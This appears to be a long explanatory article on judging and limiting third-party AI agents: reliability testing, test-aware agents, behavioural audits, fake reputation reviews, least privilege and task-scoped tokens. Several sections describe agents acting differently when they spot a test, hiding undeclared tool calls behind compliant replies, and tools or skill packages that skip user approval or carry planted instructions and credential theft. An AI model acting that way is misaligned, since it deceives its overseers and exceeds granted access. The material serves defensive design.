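A test that allows no failures often fails good agents. An agent that finds 99% of duplicates would miss at least one of the 59 about 45% of the time. If the company allows one miss, it needs 93 duplicates to support the same 95% claim, and this agent would then pass about three times in four.

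Luck matters more when many agents take the test. If 20 firms each had an agent that was exactly 95% reliable, the chance that at least one got a perfect score would be about 63%. A company that tests many candidates and picks the winner should therefore test the winner again on new tasks.

It takes fewer tasks to tell very good agents from very bad ones. In Mittal's simulation, reliable providers are right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. An unreliable provider would get five tasks right in a row about 5% of the time, compared with 66% for a reliable one. Mittal estimates that testing adds at most one extra call for each new pairing of provider and task. That seems too low, because an unreliable provider would pass a single test 55% of the time.

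### What a perfect score leaves open

The arithmetic treats the 59 duplicates as independent random draws from the work the company wants done. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, separates accuracy on a test's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is less certain because the evaluator could have drawn a different set of questions. A clear difference between two models on the test may therefore not be enough evidence that they differ on the wider population.

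The 59 duplicates in the invoice agent's test might come from only 12 suppliers. If the agent either handles a supplier's layout every time or fails on it every time, the company has made only 12 observations. Even if the company chose those suppliers at random, a perfect score would only support the claim that the agent can handle at least 78% of suppliers. And if none of the 12 sends photographed delivery notes, the test provides no evidence about photographs.

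Finding enough duplicates may also be difficult. If 2% of invoices are duplicates, the company would have to check about 2,950 invoices to collect 59. It could make some by copying real invoices and changing the numbers, but these might be easier to catch than the ones suppliers send. It also has to count false alarms separately, since an agent that flags every invoice will find every duplicate.

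Agents can also give different results on the same task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions, and the outcomes often changed. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail.

Repeated runs help the company tell whether an agent fails on the same kind of task every time or unpredictably. Suppose two agents each get 80% of tasks right. One always fails on photographs, so the company can send it only typed invoices. The other fails on different invoices each time, so a person would have to check everything. The company also needs to vary the tasks, because running one invoice 59 times shows only that the agent can handle that invoice.

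An accuracy score also counts all failures equally. Researchers at Princeton University contrast harmless failures, such as a result in the wrong format, with deleted production databases and unauthorized purchases. If an agent did something disastrous on one task in 1,000, a test of 59 tasks would miss it about 94% of the time. For failures like that, limiting what the agent can do is safer than relying on a test.

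### Whether the agent can spot the test

An agent may recognize a test and take more care over it. A dishonest firm could also send suspected tests to a better model than the one it uses for paid work.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 records of AI systems taking tests from 333 records of real use. The measure was AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The researchers asked the models directly, though, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would consider unprompted whether it was being tested, or behave differently because of it.

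Agents have more trouble recognizing tests that closely resemble real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 study of GPT-5.2, compared real use, simulated use and traditional tests on three measures of test awareness. The rates in simulated use were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while the rates in traditional tests were substantially higher.

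The company should therefore use old invoices where it can, and send them through the same account and with the same instructions as ordinary work. Before sending them, it should replace the suppliers' bank details with realistic false ones, since it hasn't yet decided to trust the firm with the real ones.

### AgentTrust: testing whether an agent keeps to its card

Finding duplicates is only part of what the company wants to know, because the agent might also do things nobody asked for. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) introduces AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent keeps to the skills on its card. The example is a weather agent whose only skill is looking up current conditions in cities. AgentTrust reads the card and generates three kinds of test request, which it calls probes. The same approach would work for an invoice agent that lists only "flag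 duplicates":

| Probe | Weather agent | Invoice agent | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the skill | The weather in Paris | Which of these bills have we already received? | Do the task |
| Outside the skill | Schedule a meeting for tomorrow | Book a flight | Refuse |
| Just beyond the skill | How much snow Boston got last winter | Which supplier has raised its prices most? | Refuse |

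According to Red Hat, violations cluster just beyond the declared skill, where a request shares vocabulary with work the agent really does.

A language model judge rates each reply for compliance from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called. It uses the probes that fall within the skill to learn which tools the agent normally uses, and a model judges whether each of those tools fits a skill on the card. Combining the compliance ratings with the tool checks reveals three kinds of violation.

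*Scope leakage* means taking on a request the agent should refuse. For example, when the weather agent is asked about hiking trails near Denver, it calls its weather tool and returns trail recommendations along with the weather. AgentTrust halves the score for this reply because the agent used a declared tool for the wrong job.

In *behavioral-textual divergence*, an agent's reply doesn't match its actions. The agent might call tools that don't match anything on its card, then reply that it can only help with weather. The reply alone would score well, but a single call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero, because Red Hat considers every other score unreliable after that.

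*Parametric override* means answering from what the model learned in training instead of using the tool. For example, an agent asked for the weather in Tokyo describes the city's usual climate without looking anything up, and the reply scores zero. An invoice agent would make the same mistake if it reported "no duplicates found" without opening the payment records.

An outside caller would have trouble using all of this, because A2A doesn't reveal a provider agent's tool calls. Without the firm's cooperation, the company could judge only the replies and would probably miss the undeclared tool call hidden by the polite refusal. It could use the contract to ask for the tool-call records, but the firm would then be supplying the evidence about itself.

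AgentTrust also uses the card to decide which requests fall within the agent's skills. Because the bookkeeping firm's card lists "pay suppliers", a payment request counts as within them, even though the company has forbidden payments. The company would do better to write probes from its own instructions. The tool records also show what an agent did more than how well it did it, since an agent can call the right tool and misread the result.

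Red Hat also worries about using one language model to judge another, a practice it calls circular validation. The two models may share blind spots, and a hostile agent could write replies that exploit a judge's known biases. Red Hat doesn't think other methods have yet been shown to work for this kind of judgment. The problem is smaller when the tester already knows the answer, because ordinary software can count how many of the 59 duplicates an agent listed.

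AgentTrust is also limited to exchanges with a single request and reply. An agent with dozens of tools is hard to assess because the probes may never trigger some of its legitimate tools.

### Who checks the evaluator?

If 40 companies are considering the same bookkeeping agent, one evaluator could run 299 tasks and share the result. Otherwise, each company would have to run its own 299, for a total of nearly 12,000. But the companies would need a reason to trust the evaluator.

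A signature alone doesn't show that an agent can do what it claims. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, puts each skill in a signed credential and concludes that an agent therefore cannot advertise capabilities it doesn't have. But the checks it describes cover the credential's issuer and the agent's identity and permissions, not how well the agent performs the skill.

Mittal wants providers to publish the evidence behind a claim. A provider might state that its agent summarizes contract clauses with about 91% reliability and name the test and its date. It might also warn that accuracy falls on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens (units of text) and set the claim to expire after 30 days. With an attestation, a third party would sign figures like these.

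Mittal proposes that the evaluator publish a signed transcript of a public test, along with the random seed, a number that lets others repeat any random choices. Anyone could then rerun the test, so callers wouldn't have to trust the evaluator's report. The attestations would go into a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. Web browsers already use such logs to expose certificate authorities that issue certificates they shouldn't.

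The evaluator could also post a bond, money that it loses to a harmed caller if a rerun shows that it inflated the score. Suppose a false attestation would earn a cheap provider an extra $3.50 a task over 1,000 tasks and has a 10% chance of being caught. The provider could offer the evaluator up to $3,500 to cheat, so the bond would have to exceed $35,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Few evaluators would post that much for each small agent, so frequent reruns matter at least as much as large bonds.

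Finally, callers can compare an evaluator's predictions with the results they get, and stop relying on an evaluator that regularly overrates agents. According to Mittal, no other authority needs to vouch for the evaluator, because callers judge it by real work. A caller that trusts no evaluator can still run its own tests.

Mittal admits that collusion can still be profitable until callers have enough results to notice it, and that reruns cost money. A log can expose a made-up score but not a biased choice of tests. That gap is serious because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns, agents' rankings can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge. An evaluator could favor the bookkeeping firm without faking anything, just by testing mostly clean, typed invoices.

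Another weakness of public tests is that developers can train on them. An evaluation program that NIST launched in July 2026 keeps its test data secret from developers. As PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains, this prevents test questions from getting into training data and inflating scores. But outsiders can't rerun a secret test, so they have to trust the institution running it. An evaluator could keep its tasks secret while they are in use and publish them when it replaces them.

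A rerun may also produce different results from those an honest evaluator reported, because the provider has changed its model since the first test or because the agent answers differently the second time. An auditor would have to rule out both explanations before taking anyone's bond.

### Customer ratings and fake customers

Records of past work cover real jobs and need no special test. The largest open attempt to collect them for agents is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains (shared public databases that no single company controls). De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it as an extension of A2A for agents with no existing relationship, because they thought A2A assumed that agents already trusted each other.

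Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a draft standard, has one registry for agents' identities, another for customers' feedback, and a third for independent checks of an agent's work. The draft acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that advertised skills work. It also acknowledges that an agent's reputation can still be inflated by a *Sybil attack*, in which one person controls many fake customers that appear independent.

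Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all the identity and feedback records on three blockchains from the registries' launch in January and February 2026 until 13 May. By then the registries held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as likely fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
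| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents left with no reviews after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same original source of money. This is evidence of coordination but not proof, since unrelated people could get their first funds from the same exchange. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated posting than independent opinion.

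The contracts stop an agent's registered owner from reviewing it, but the owner can review it from another account. The later draft required the agent to authorize each reviewer when it accepted a task, but the live contracts that Xiong and colleagues describe do not. Restoring this requirement would keep out some spam, but an agent could then refuse to authorize customers it expected to complain.

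A single review can ruin an agent's average because the contracts accept numbers of almost any size. To move an average of *m* over *n* reviews to a target *t*, an attacker posts one review with the value (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, so one review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Limiting review scores to between 0 and 100 would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it. An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 could raise its average to 90 with ten fake perfect scores, which would cost less than three cents on Base. The scores also aren't always comparable, because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale under the same label, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars.

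Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median score, limiting each reviewer's influence, counting reviewers funded from the same source as one reviewer, and tying each review to a real payment or task. These changes would help, but a firm could still pay itself through a second account and lose little more than the transaction fee. The researchers therefore also want the cost of influencing a score to rise with the value at stake.

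*AgentValve* (2026) proposes another defense, which limits how much trust honest agents can extend to a whole region of the network. An attacker can't raise that limit by creating more fake identities inside the region.

The standard's registry for independent checks might be more useful than customer ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks during their study. They mostly measured the weakest form of evidence in the design.

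### Microsoft's trust scores

A company or platform can avoid many fake reviews by keeping the scores itself. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, gives each agent a score from 0 to 1,000. Policy compliance and security each count for 25%, output quality for 20%, and efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents for 15% each. A new agent starts at 500, and by default other agents don't trust it until it reaches 700.

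A score like this can hide what the caller cares about most. If each part uses the same scale, an agent with zero for output quality and perfect marks for everything else would score 800. The manufacturing company would see an agent rated as trusted, even though it never catches a duplicate. The company would learn more from the separate marks, and most from a mark for this kind of work.

The starting score of 500 also gives low-scoring agents a reason to register again under a new name. By default, agents with scores from 300 to 499 can't communicate through the system, while those from 500 to 699 have restricted access. An agent that has fallen to 350 would therefore be better off registering again, unless the registry checks who is behind new registrations. Starting every agent at zero would remove that incentive, but it would put honest newcomers even further below the threshold.

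Microsoft's draft guards against some easy ways to cheat. Agents may report their own scores, but other agents must use the registry's figure when deciding on access. Third parties can endorse an agent, but because nobody signs these endorsements yet, the draft says to treat them as information, not proof. It also recommends lowering the score of an agent that nobody has checked recently, though it leaves the rate to each developer.

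### Testing again after a change

All this evidence describes the agent as it was when somebody tested or used it. Donheiser (2026), in *Behavioral testing for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that behaves differently in production after an update that passed all its automated tests. Mittal proposes that a new version should cancel earlier evidence and trigger new tests, and that attestations should expire even without an announced change.

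When the bookkeeping firm announces a new model, the company should repeat the full test, preferably with new invoices. The firm has already seen the old ones and might have used them to improve its agent, which would make the second score too high.

To detect unannounced changes, the company can plant a few known duplicates, say five, in each month's work. If the agent's success rate fell from 95% to 60%, it would find all five only about 8% of the time, so the company would probably notice within a month. But an unchanged agent would also miss at least one in about 23% of months, so a single miss justifies a larger test but not dismissing the firm.

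### What a good result can justify

If the agent passes, the company has good reason to hire it for the kind of invoices it was tested on. The finance director would need other evidence before giving it more authority, such as permission to schedule small payments, because an agent that is good at finding duplicates may still send money to the wrong account.

Microsoft's draft records permissions separately from trust scores. In one of its worked examples, an agent with a trust score of 800 asks to run a database query. The score is above the 700 threshold, so the system will interact with the agent, but it refuses the query because the agent only has permission to read data.

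## Why an advertised skill should grant no permission

A good test result gives the manufacturing company a reason to hire the bookkeeping firm's agent, but somebody still has to decide what the agent may access. Nothing in an agent's description of itself should increase what the agent may do, so software shouldn't set permissions from the card, even though the card conveniently lists what the agent does.

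A designer can test whether advertised skills grant permission by rewriting an agent's card to list every skill imaginable, including "pay suppliers" and "administer payroll", and changing nothing else. The agent's permissions should stay the same, including the scopes on its tokens, the files it can open and the actions it can take without anyone's approval. If any of these has grown, the design is faulty.

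The comparison has to be for the same agent doing the same job. A card that overstates an agent's skills might bring it extra work, and it would then get whatever access that work requires. Screening and approved lists defend against this weakness in how the caller chooses agents.

### Three limits on a grant

The rule can be written as a formula about sets of permitted actions:

*G* ⊆ *P* ∩ *D* ∩ *T*

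*P* is the set of actions that company policy allows this agent to take, once the company has confirmed its identity. *D* is the set that the delegator, here the purchasing agent, may pass on. *T* is the set that the task needs. The grant, *G*, can include only actions that appear in all three sets.

For the invoice job, the sets might look like this:

| Action | Policy allows it | Purchasing agent may pass it on | Task needs it | Can be granted |
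|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this month's invoices | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read past payments | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read supplier contracts | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mark an invoice as a duplicate | yes | no | yes | no |
| Read company card statements | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pay suppliers | no | no | no | no |

Card statements would help the agent find bills already paid by card, but they also show employees' travel, so the company doesn't let outside firms see them. The purchasing agent can only read the accounting system, so an employee will have to mark the duplicates. The finance director can also grant less access than the table allows, perhaps starting with one week's invoices.

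No column depends on the card, so the firm can't change any answer by adding skills to it. The "task needs it" column is the easiest to corrupt, though. If the purchasing agent's model reads the card before working out what the task needs, a phrase like "requires payment access to confirm duplicates" could end up in the list of needs. The company should settle that list before the model reads any cards, or use a fixed template for routine jobs. If the firm has a real need that nobody foresaw, such as access to credit notes, it can ask, and someone entitled to decide can agree or refuse.

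A company might also use the card only to remove access, for instance by denying access to past payments to any agent that doesn't list duplicate checking. Strictly, this fails the test, because adding the skill to the card restores access. It does little harm, since the agent never gets more than the three sets allow, but it would be simpler not to hire that agent for duplicate checking.

AGNTCY suggests a similar limit for callers. A2A requests have no field that names the skill a caller wants, so AGNTCY sketches an extension in which the caller declares it. The declaration could narrow the caller's existing permissions but never widen them. Otherwise a caller could claim authority it doesn't have, and the provider might honour the claim.

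### A formula that fails the test

spinchange's *A2A Capability Lattice* (2026), a draft note that credits the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its author, uses a very similar formula that gives the wrong answer. It defines what a provider agent can effectively do for a caller as the intersection of the skills on the provider's card and the caller's scope.

Suppose the finance department has an agent that may read invoices, flag duplicates and pay suppliers, and it hands the duplicate check to the bookkeeping firm's agent. While the firm's card lists only "read invoices" and "flag duplicates", the intersection of the finance agent's permissions and the card's skills contains those two. When the firm adds "pay suppliers" to the card, the intersection contains all three, although the job is the same and nobody at the company has decided anything.

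The formula lets a provider choose how much of the caller's authority it receives, and a provider that lists every skill receives all of it. The formula still looks safe because the result can never exceed the caller's own authority, as the note emphasizes. The fault could also stay hidden for a long time because the purchasing agent has no payment authority, so the formula gives the right result about payments for that caller.

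The intersection correctly predicts which requests the provider will accept, but it is a mistake to treat it as a list of what the provider may do with the company's accounts.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

The rule follows from two principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on computer security.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer privileged programs that can interfere with one another, and fewer to examine after someone misuses a privilege. Their argument applies even if no program is malicious. A card describes what an agent can do for all its customers, which usually exceeds what a single customer's job requires. Even if the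 invoice agent were excellent at paying suppliers, giving it payment access for a duplicate check would add risk without improving the check.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system should deny everything except what it explicitly permits, instead of allowing everything except what it explicitly forbids. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that if a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, the system refuses it and somebody soon complains, but if the designer forgets to forbid something, the system allows it and people may not notice because everything appears to work.

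A company might start from an agent's card and block the skills that look dangerous, such as "pay suppliers". If the firm that runs the agent adds "settle accounts" a month later, the block won't cover it. If the company instead lists the skills it permits, the new skill gets no access until someone decides that it should.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that one party induces to misuse authority that another party gave it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating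 system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler destroyed the billing information.

Hardy considered several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse to write any customer's output to that directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to put output there. Each new rule either made a secure program insecure or broke a legitimate one, and the conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy concluded that the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and couldn't specify which to use for a particular file.

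The purchasing agent could get into the same trouble. It has the company's access to the accounting system, and it reads text from outside providers. Suppose it can write to a folder called "approved for payment", and the bookkeeping firm's agent, which has no access to that folder, asks it to save a batch of invoices there. If the purchasing agent complies, the accounting system records an ordinary write by a permitted program, and the finance department may pay the invoices.

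Treating a listed skill as a permission allows the same failure, because the provider names an action and the caller's authority makes it possible.

### Two meanings of "capability"

The rule can sound wrong to a security engineer, because in security theory a "capability" does carry authority.

That use of the word dates from a 1966 design for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. A capability pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, for example read it but not change it. The system's trusted core maintained these lists, so a program couldn't add entries on its own. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object it names.

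When people call a skill on an Agent Card a "capability", they mean an ability. The bookkeeping firm can add a skill to the card by typing a sentence.

Hardy proposed capabilities as the solution to the confused deputy problem. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the file that receives debugging output. The customer in the story would have had no capability for the billing file, and so couldn't have passed one to the compiler. In this approach, now known as object-capability security, a single reference both designates an object and authorizes its use. The program never has to match a bare name with a general permission, so it can't combine them wrongly.

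A capability system can still keep skills separate from permissions. Hardy objected to names that work only because the program using them already has broad access, and a skill on a card is such a name. A capability carries authority because someone who controlled the object issued it. The bookkeeping firm could issue a capability for its own duplicate-checking service, but not for the manufacturing company's bank account. Rewriting the card creates no capabilities, so a system built on capabilities can pass the test.

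The company could borrow the idea by sending the firm's agent a reference that opens only this month's invoices, instead of a folder name and a general login. It should tie the reference to the agent's key so that someone who copies it can't use it. Hardy had a stake in the argument because he worked for Key Logic, which built a capability-based operating system. Most companies would be adding capabilities to older mechanisms, and Hardy warned that systems built this way sometimes suffered the drawbacks of both.

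### Tool annotations that skip approval

Some current designs let a self-description remove a safeguard. An MCP server, which offers tools to AI applications, can attach four true-or-false hints to each tool: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with outside systems. According to the Model Context Protocol's blog (2026), the most common use of these hints is deciding when to ask the user for confirmation.

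The server's developer writes the hints, and MCP requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, wondered how an application could use information it couldn't trust. MCP's maintainers left each application to decide how much weight to give the hints.

Some software companies' manuals are less cautious. Salesforce's *General Best Practices* says that well-behaved applications run read-only tools automatically, and Outreach's *Tool Annotations* calls tools with the read-only hint "safe to auto-approve".

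Suppose a server labels its file-deletion tool as read-only. An application that relies on that label will delete files without asking the user first. The user's approval was what gave the tool permission, and the server's developer has bypassed it by changing one value. At Salesforce, every call runs with the permissions of the user who authorized the connection, so a mislabelled tool can't reach records that the user can't. But it could still change records the user is allowed to change, without asking first.

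Under MCP's cautious default, an application should assume that a tool without hints is destructive. But this means a developer who wants fewer prompts has to add claims about the tool.

Even an accurate read-only hint doesn't make a tool safe to run without approval. A tool that searches email only reads, but it may bring an attacker's instructions into the model's context. If the agent also has access to private data and a way to send messages, those instructions could lead it to leak the data.

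The blog distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which is enforced. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, the maintainers want authorization or the software that runs the tool to provide the guarantee. By that standard, a read-only hint from an unfamiliar server shouldn't determine whether the user is asked for approval.

### Skill packages that approve their own tools

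Whoever writes a skill package, an installable set of instructions for an agent, can openly request that the agent need fewer approvals. The Agent Skills *Specification* has an optional, experimental field called "allowed-tools" for listing tools that are "pre-approved to run".

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that in at least one major agent, the field listing a skill package's tools removes confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available, even though the field's name suggests a restriction. An author can therefore give the package more freedom by adding a tool to the list, which violates the principle that an advertised skill should grant no permission.

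Pandey and colleagues studied 6,309 skill packages from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 whose headers their software could read, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declarations understated what the package could do. A skill package loses no access by leaving a tool off its list. Phone apps and browser extensions, by contrast, tend to request more access than they need, because the system blocks anything they haven't requested.

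These figures are estimates because the researchers used language models to judge what each package could do from its files. They found evidence that half the packages could use a shell, a command line that can run almost any program. When the researchers ran nearly all the packages in a closed environment, about one in twelve used a shell, though a single run uses only part of a package.

Approving shell access makes the rest of a tool list nearly meaningless, because the agent can use the shell to read, write and send files. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 scientific packages. Of the 100 that declare their tools, 94 list a shell.

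*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a stricter design in which software checks each action against the package's declared permissions while the package runs, then allows it, asks the user or denies it. This would at least stop a package from quietly exceeding its declaration. Whether such a design passes the test depends on who approves the declaration. If the agent's owner sets a limit first, an author gains nothing by asking for more, but if the owner accepts whatever the author lists, the author still decides what the package is allowed to do.

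### The OpenClaw marketplace audit

Installing a skill package can give its author control over everything the agent can reach. OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs packages from a marketplace called ClawHub. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that nothing separates a package from the agent's own authority, so the package's author can act through the accounts the agent has logged into. Pandey and colleagues explain that installation lets the package direct an agent that already has plenty of privileges, rather than creating new ones.

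Red Hat cites a 2026 audit that found 12% of packages on ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace, to be malicious. The figure matches a count by the security company Koi (2026), which examined all 2,857 packages then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9%. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported Koi's count on 3 February.

Of those 341 packages, 335 appeared to come from one campaign, so the 12% mostly reflects how many packages a single group uploaded. The other six made up 0.2% of the marketplace.

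Packages in the main campaign included instructions to install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and other data. One of the other six was disguised as a weather tool. It read the file where the agent kept its credentials and sent the contents to an outside web address. A weather tool doesn't need those credentials, so limiting the package's permissions to what its task required would have stopped the theft even if nobody had noticed the malicious code. The fake prerequisites are harder to stop this way, because a user who installs a program by hand bypasses the agent's permissions.

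Other counts of malicious packages on ClawHub gave different results. Unit 42 also relates an early estimate by the security company Bitdefender:

| Count | Period in 2026 | Packages flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Reported in early February | not given | about 17% |
| Koi, original audit | Early February | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 of over 10,700 | under 8% |
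| Pandey and colleagues | July and August | 85 of 2,362 | 3.6% |

These figures don't show that the marketplace became safer. Pandey and colleagues used a different method and left out packages that nobody installs, which probably include many mass uploads. Koi also sells a product for managing this risk. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 repeats Koi's count, but the company lists Koi's product among its own, so this isn't independent confirmation.

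ClawHub began scanning packages after the February reports, but Unit 42 found five malicious packages between February and May that ClawHub hadn't blocked. One hid its malware in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. That package could have done little without shell access. Another was presented as a financial adviser and fetched its recommendations from the publisher's server, including links that earned the publisher a commission. Limiting its access would have helped less, since it needed only a web connection and a user who trusted its advice.

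Removing every malicious package would also leave most of the excess access in place. Across both marketplaces, Pandey and colleagues rated 1,621 packages as giving high or critical exposure, and 1,306 of those were not judged malicious. A benign package can misuse the same access if it has a bug or follows instructions planted in a web page.

### Approval fatigue

If descriptions grant no permissions, people may have to approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), an announcement from a company that connects agents to business software, describes a choice between approving every call, which makes the safeguard "theatre", and blocking all changes, which leaves the agent unable to act. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on closed environments instead.

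But the rule limits who can make a grant, and a single grant can cover thousands of actions. The finance director could approve read access to each month's invoices for a year, and the agent would not need to ask about each one. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a setup check for its coding agent that offers to pre-approve some read-only commands but changes nothing until the user confirms.

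A company can also classify tools itself. An engineer could check that a tool called "list_contacts" only reads data, and record this in the company's settings so that the agent can use it without a prompt. The server's annotations might save the engineer time by suggesting an answer. If the server's developer later marked "delete_contact" as read-only, the company's record wouldn't change. The engineer has to check every tool, and check again after updates. Where the system offers a read-only login, the company should use it, because the agent then can't change data even if a tool is mislabeled.

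### Company registries

If a company reviews agents before adding them to its private registry, staff may reasonably treat a listing as permission to use the agent. MCP's maintainers similarly accept that annotations can help set policy when a company runs its own tool servers behind a login.

In such a registry, the reviewer's decision grants permission, and the registry stores that decision beside the description. The two still need separate fields, and only reviewers should be able to edit the approved permissions, so that changes to the provider's card don't affect them. If the registry instead fetches the current card and treats every skill on it as approved, the provider can give itself permissions by editing the card.

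A reviewer with the authority to approve skills may fill in that field by copying them from the card. The listing still covers only the policy part of the formula. The reviewer might approve the bookkeeping agent for invoice work in general, but the purchasing agent can share only the invoices it has the right to share, and a job involving ten invoices doesn't need access to ten thousand.

### Sending a task already discloses data

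The most serious objection is that the purchasing agent can give data away without issuing any permission, by including the invoices in its message. If the provider was chosen for its persuasive card, it has in effect obtained the suppliers' bank details through the card's wording. The company can't undo this by cancelling a token, because the provider already has the file.

Saltzer and Schroeder use *confinement* to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. The company could try to confine software on its own computers, but the bookkeeping firm's agent runs on the firm's computers.

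The rule must therefore cover messages as well as tokens. Before the purchasing agent sends anything, the company's software should check whether policy allows this provider to see it, whether the purchasing agent may share it, and whether the task needs it. A basic check for duplicate bills needs each supplier's name and each bill's number, date and amount. It doesn't need bank details, so the software can remove them.

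The company's policy might limit providers it doesn't know to made-up invoices, so that a provider with a persuasive card could get a trial but no real data.

Even a search can reveal sensitive information. If the purchasing agent asks a public registry for help checking a named supplier's invoices for fraud, the registry's operator learns that the company suspects that supplier. Searching for "duplicate invoice detection" would find the same agents without naming the supplier.

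## Granting and checking permission for one task

The manufacturing company has decided that the bookkeeping firm's agent may read November's invoices and the past year's payments, and nothing else. The company's accounting system has to enforce that decision each time the agent makes a request, usually by checking a token.

### A token for November's invoices

The grant takes four steps:

1. The purchasing agent opens a task with the firm's agent. The firm's agent then connects to the company's authorization server and proves who it is with its private key.
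2. The authorization server checks what company policy allows this agent, what the purchasing agent may pass on and what the task needs. Only read access to the invoices and past payments passes all three checks.
3. The server puts this permission in a token, signs it and sends it to the firm's agent.
4. The agent presents the token with every request for a record, and the accounting system checks it before answering.

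The token might look like this, in a layout adapted from an example by AGNTCY:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.maker.example",
  "sub": "finance.director@maker.example",
  "act": { "sub": "ledger.example/invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "accounts.maker.example",
  "exp": 1796058000,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy..." },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "task-4471" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "agentic_task",
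      "actions": ["read"],
      "datatypes": ["invoices:2026-11", "payments:2025-12/2026-11"]
    }
  ]
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The authorization server that signed the token |
| sub | The person whose authority is behind the grant |
| act | The agent that acts on this authority |
| aud | The intended recipient, meaning the only system that should accept the token |
| exp | The expiry time, here 17:00 UTC on 30 November 2026, in seconds since 1970 |
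| cnf | A fingerprint of the agent's public key |
| a2a | The A2A task that the grant belongs to |
| authorization_details | The permitted action and records |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an ordinary OAuth scope like "files.read" doesn't specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, the number of uses or an expiry when the task ends.

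The bookkeeping firm writes its own Agent Card, but the authorization server issues and signs its token. If the firm added "pay" to the token's list of actions, the signature would no longer match.

### Refusing the payment request

Suppose the firm's agent finishes its checks at three in the afternoon and asks the accounting system to pay the 212 invoices it found in order. It sends the same token, and the system runs through its checks:

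| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Yes |
| Is the token still in date? | Yes, for another two hours |
| Is it meant for this system? | Yes |
| Does the sender hold the matching private key? | Yes |
| Does it allow this action on these records? | No, it allows "read" and the request is "pay" |

The accounting system rejects the request, even though the card lists "pay suppliers" and the agent may do it well for other customers. It would also reject a request from the agent for October's invoices, because the token covers only November's.

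A signature check alone can't show whether somebody has cancelled a grant or how often the agent has used the token. If the finance director cancels a grant at half past three, a system that checks only the token will keep accepting it until it expires at five. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a permission system that records cancellations and remaining uses outside the token. Its gateway verifies the token's signed fields, then checks those records.

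### Binding a token to its holder and recipient

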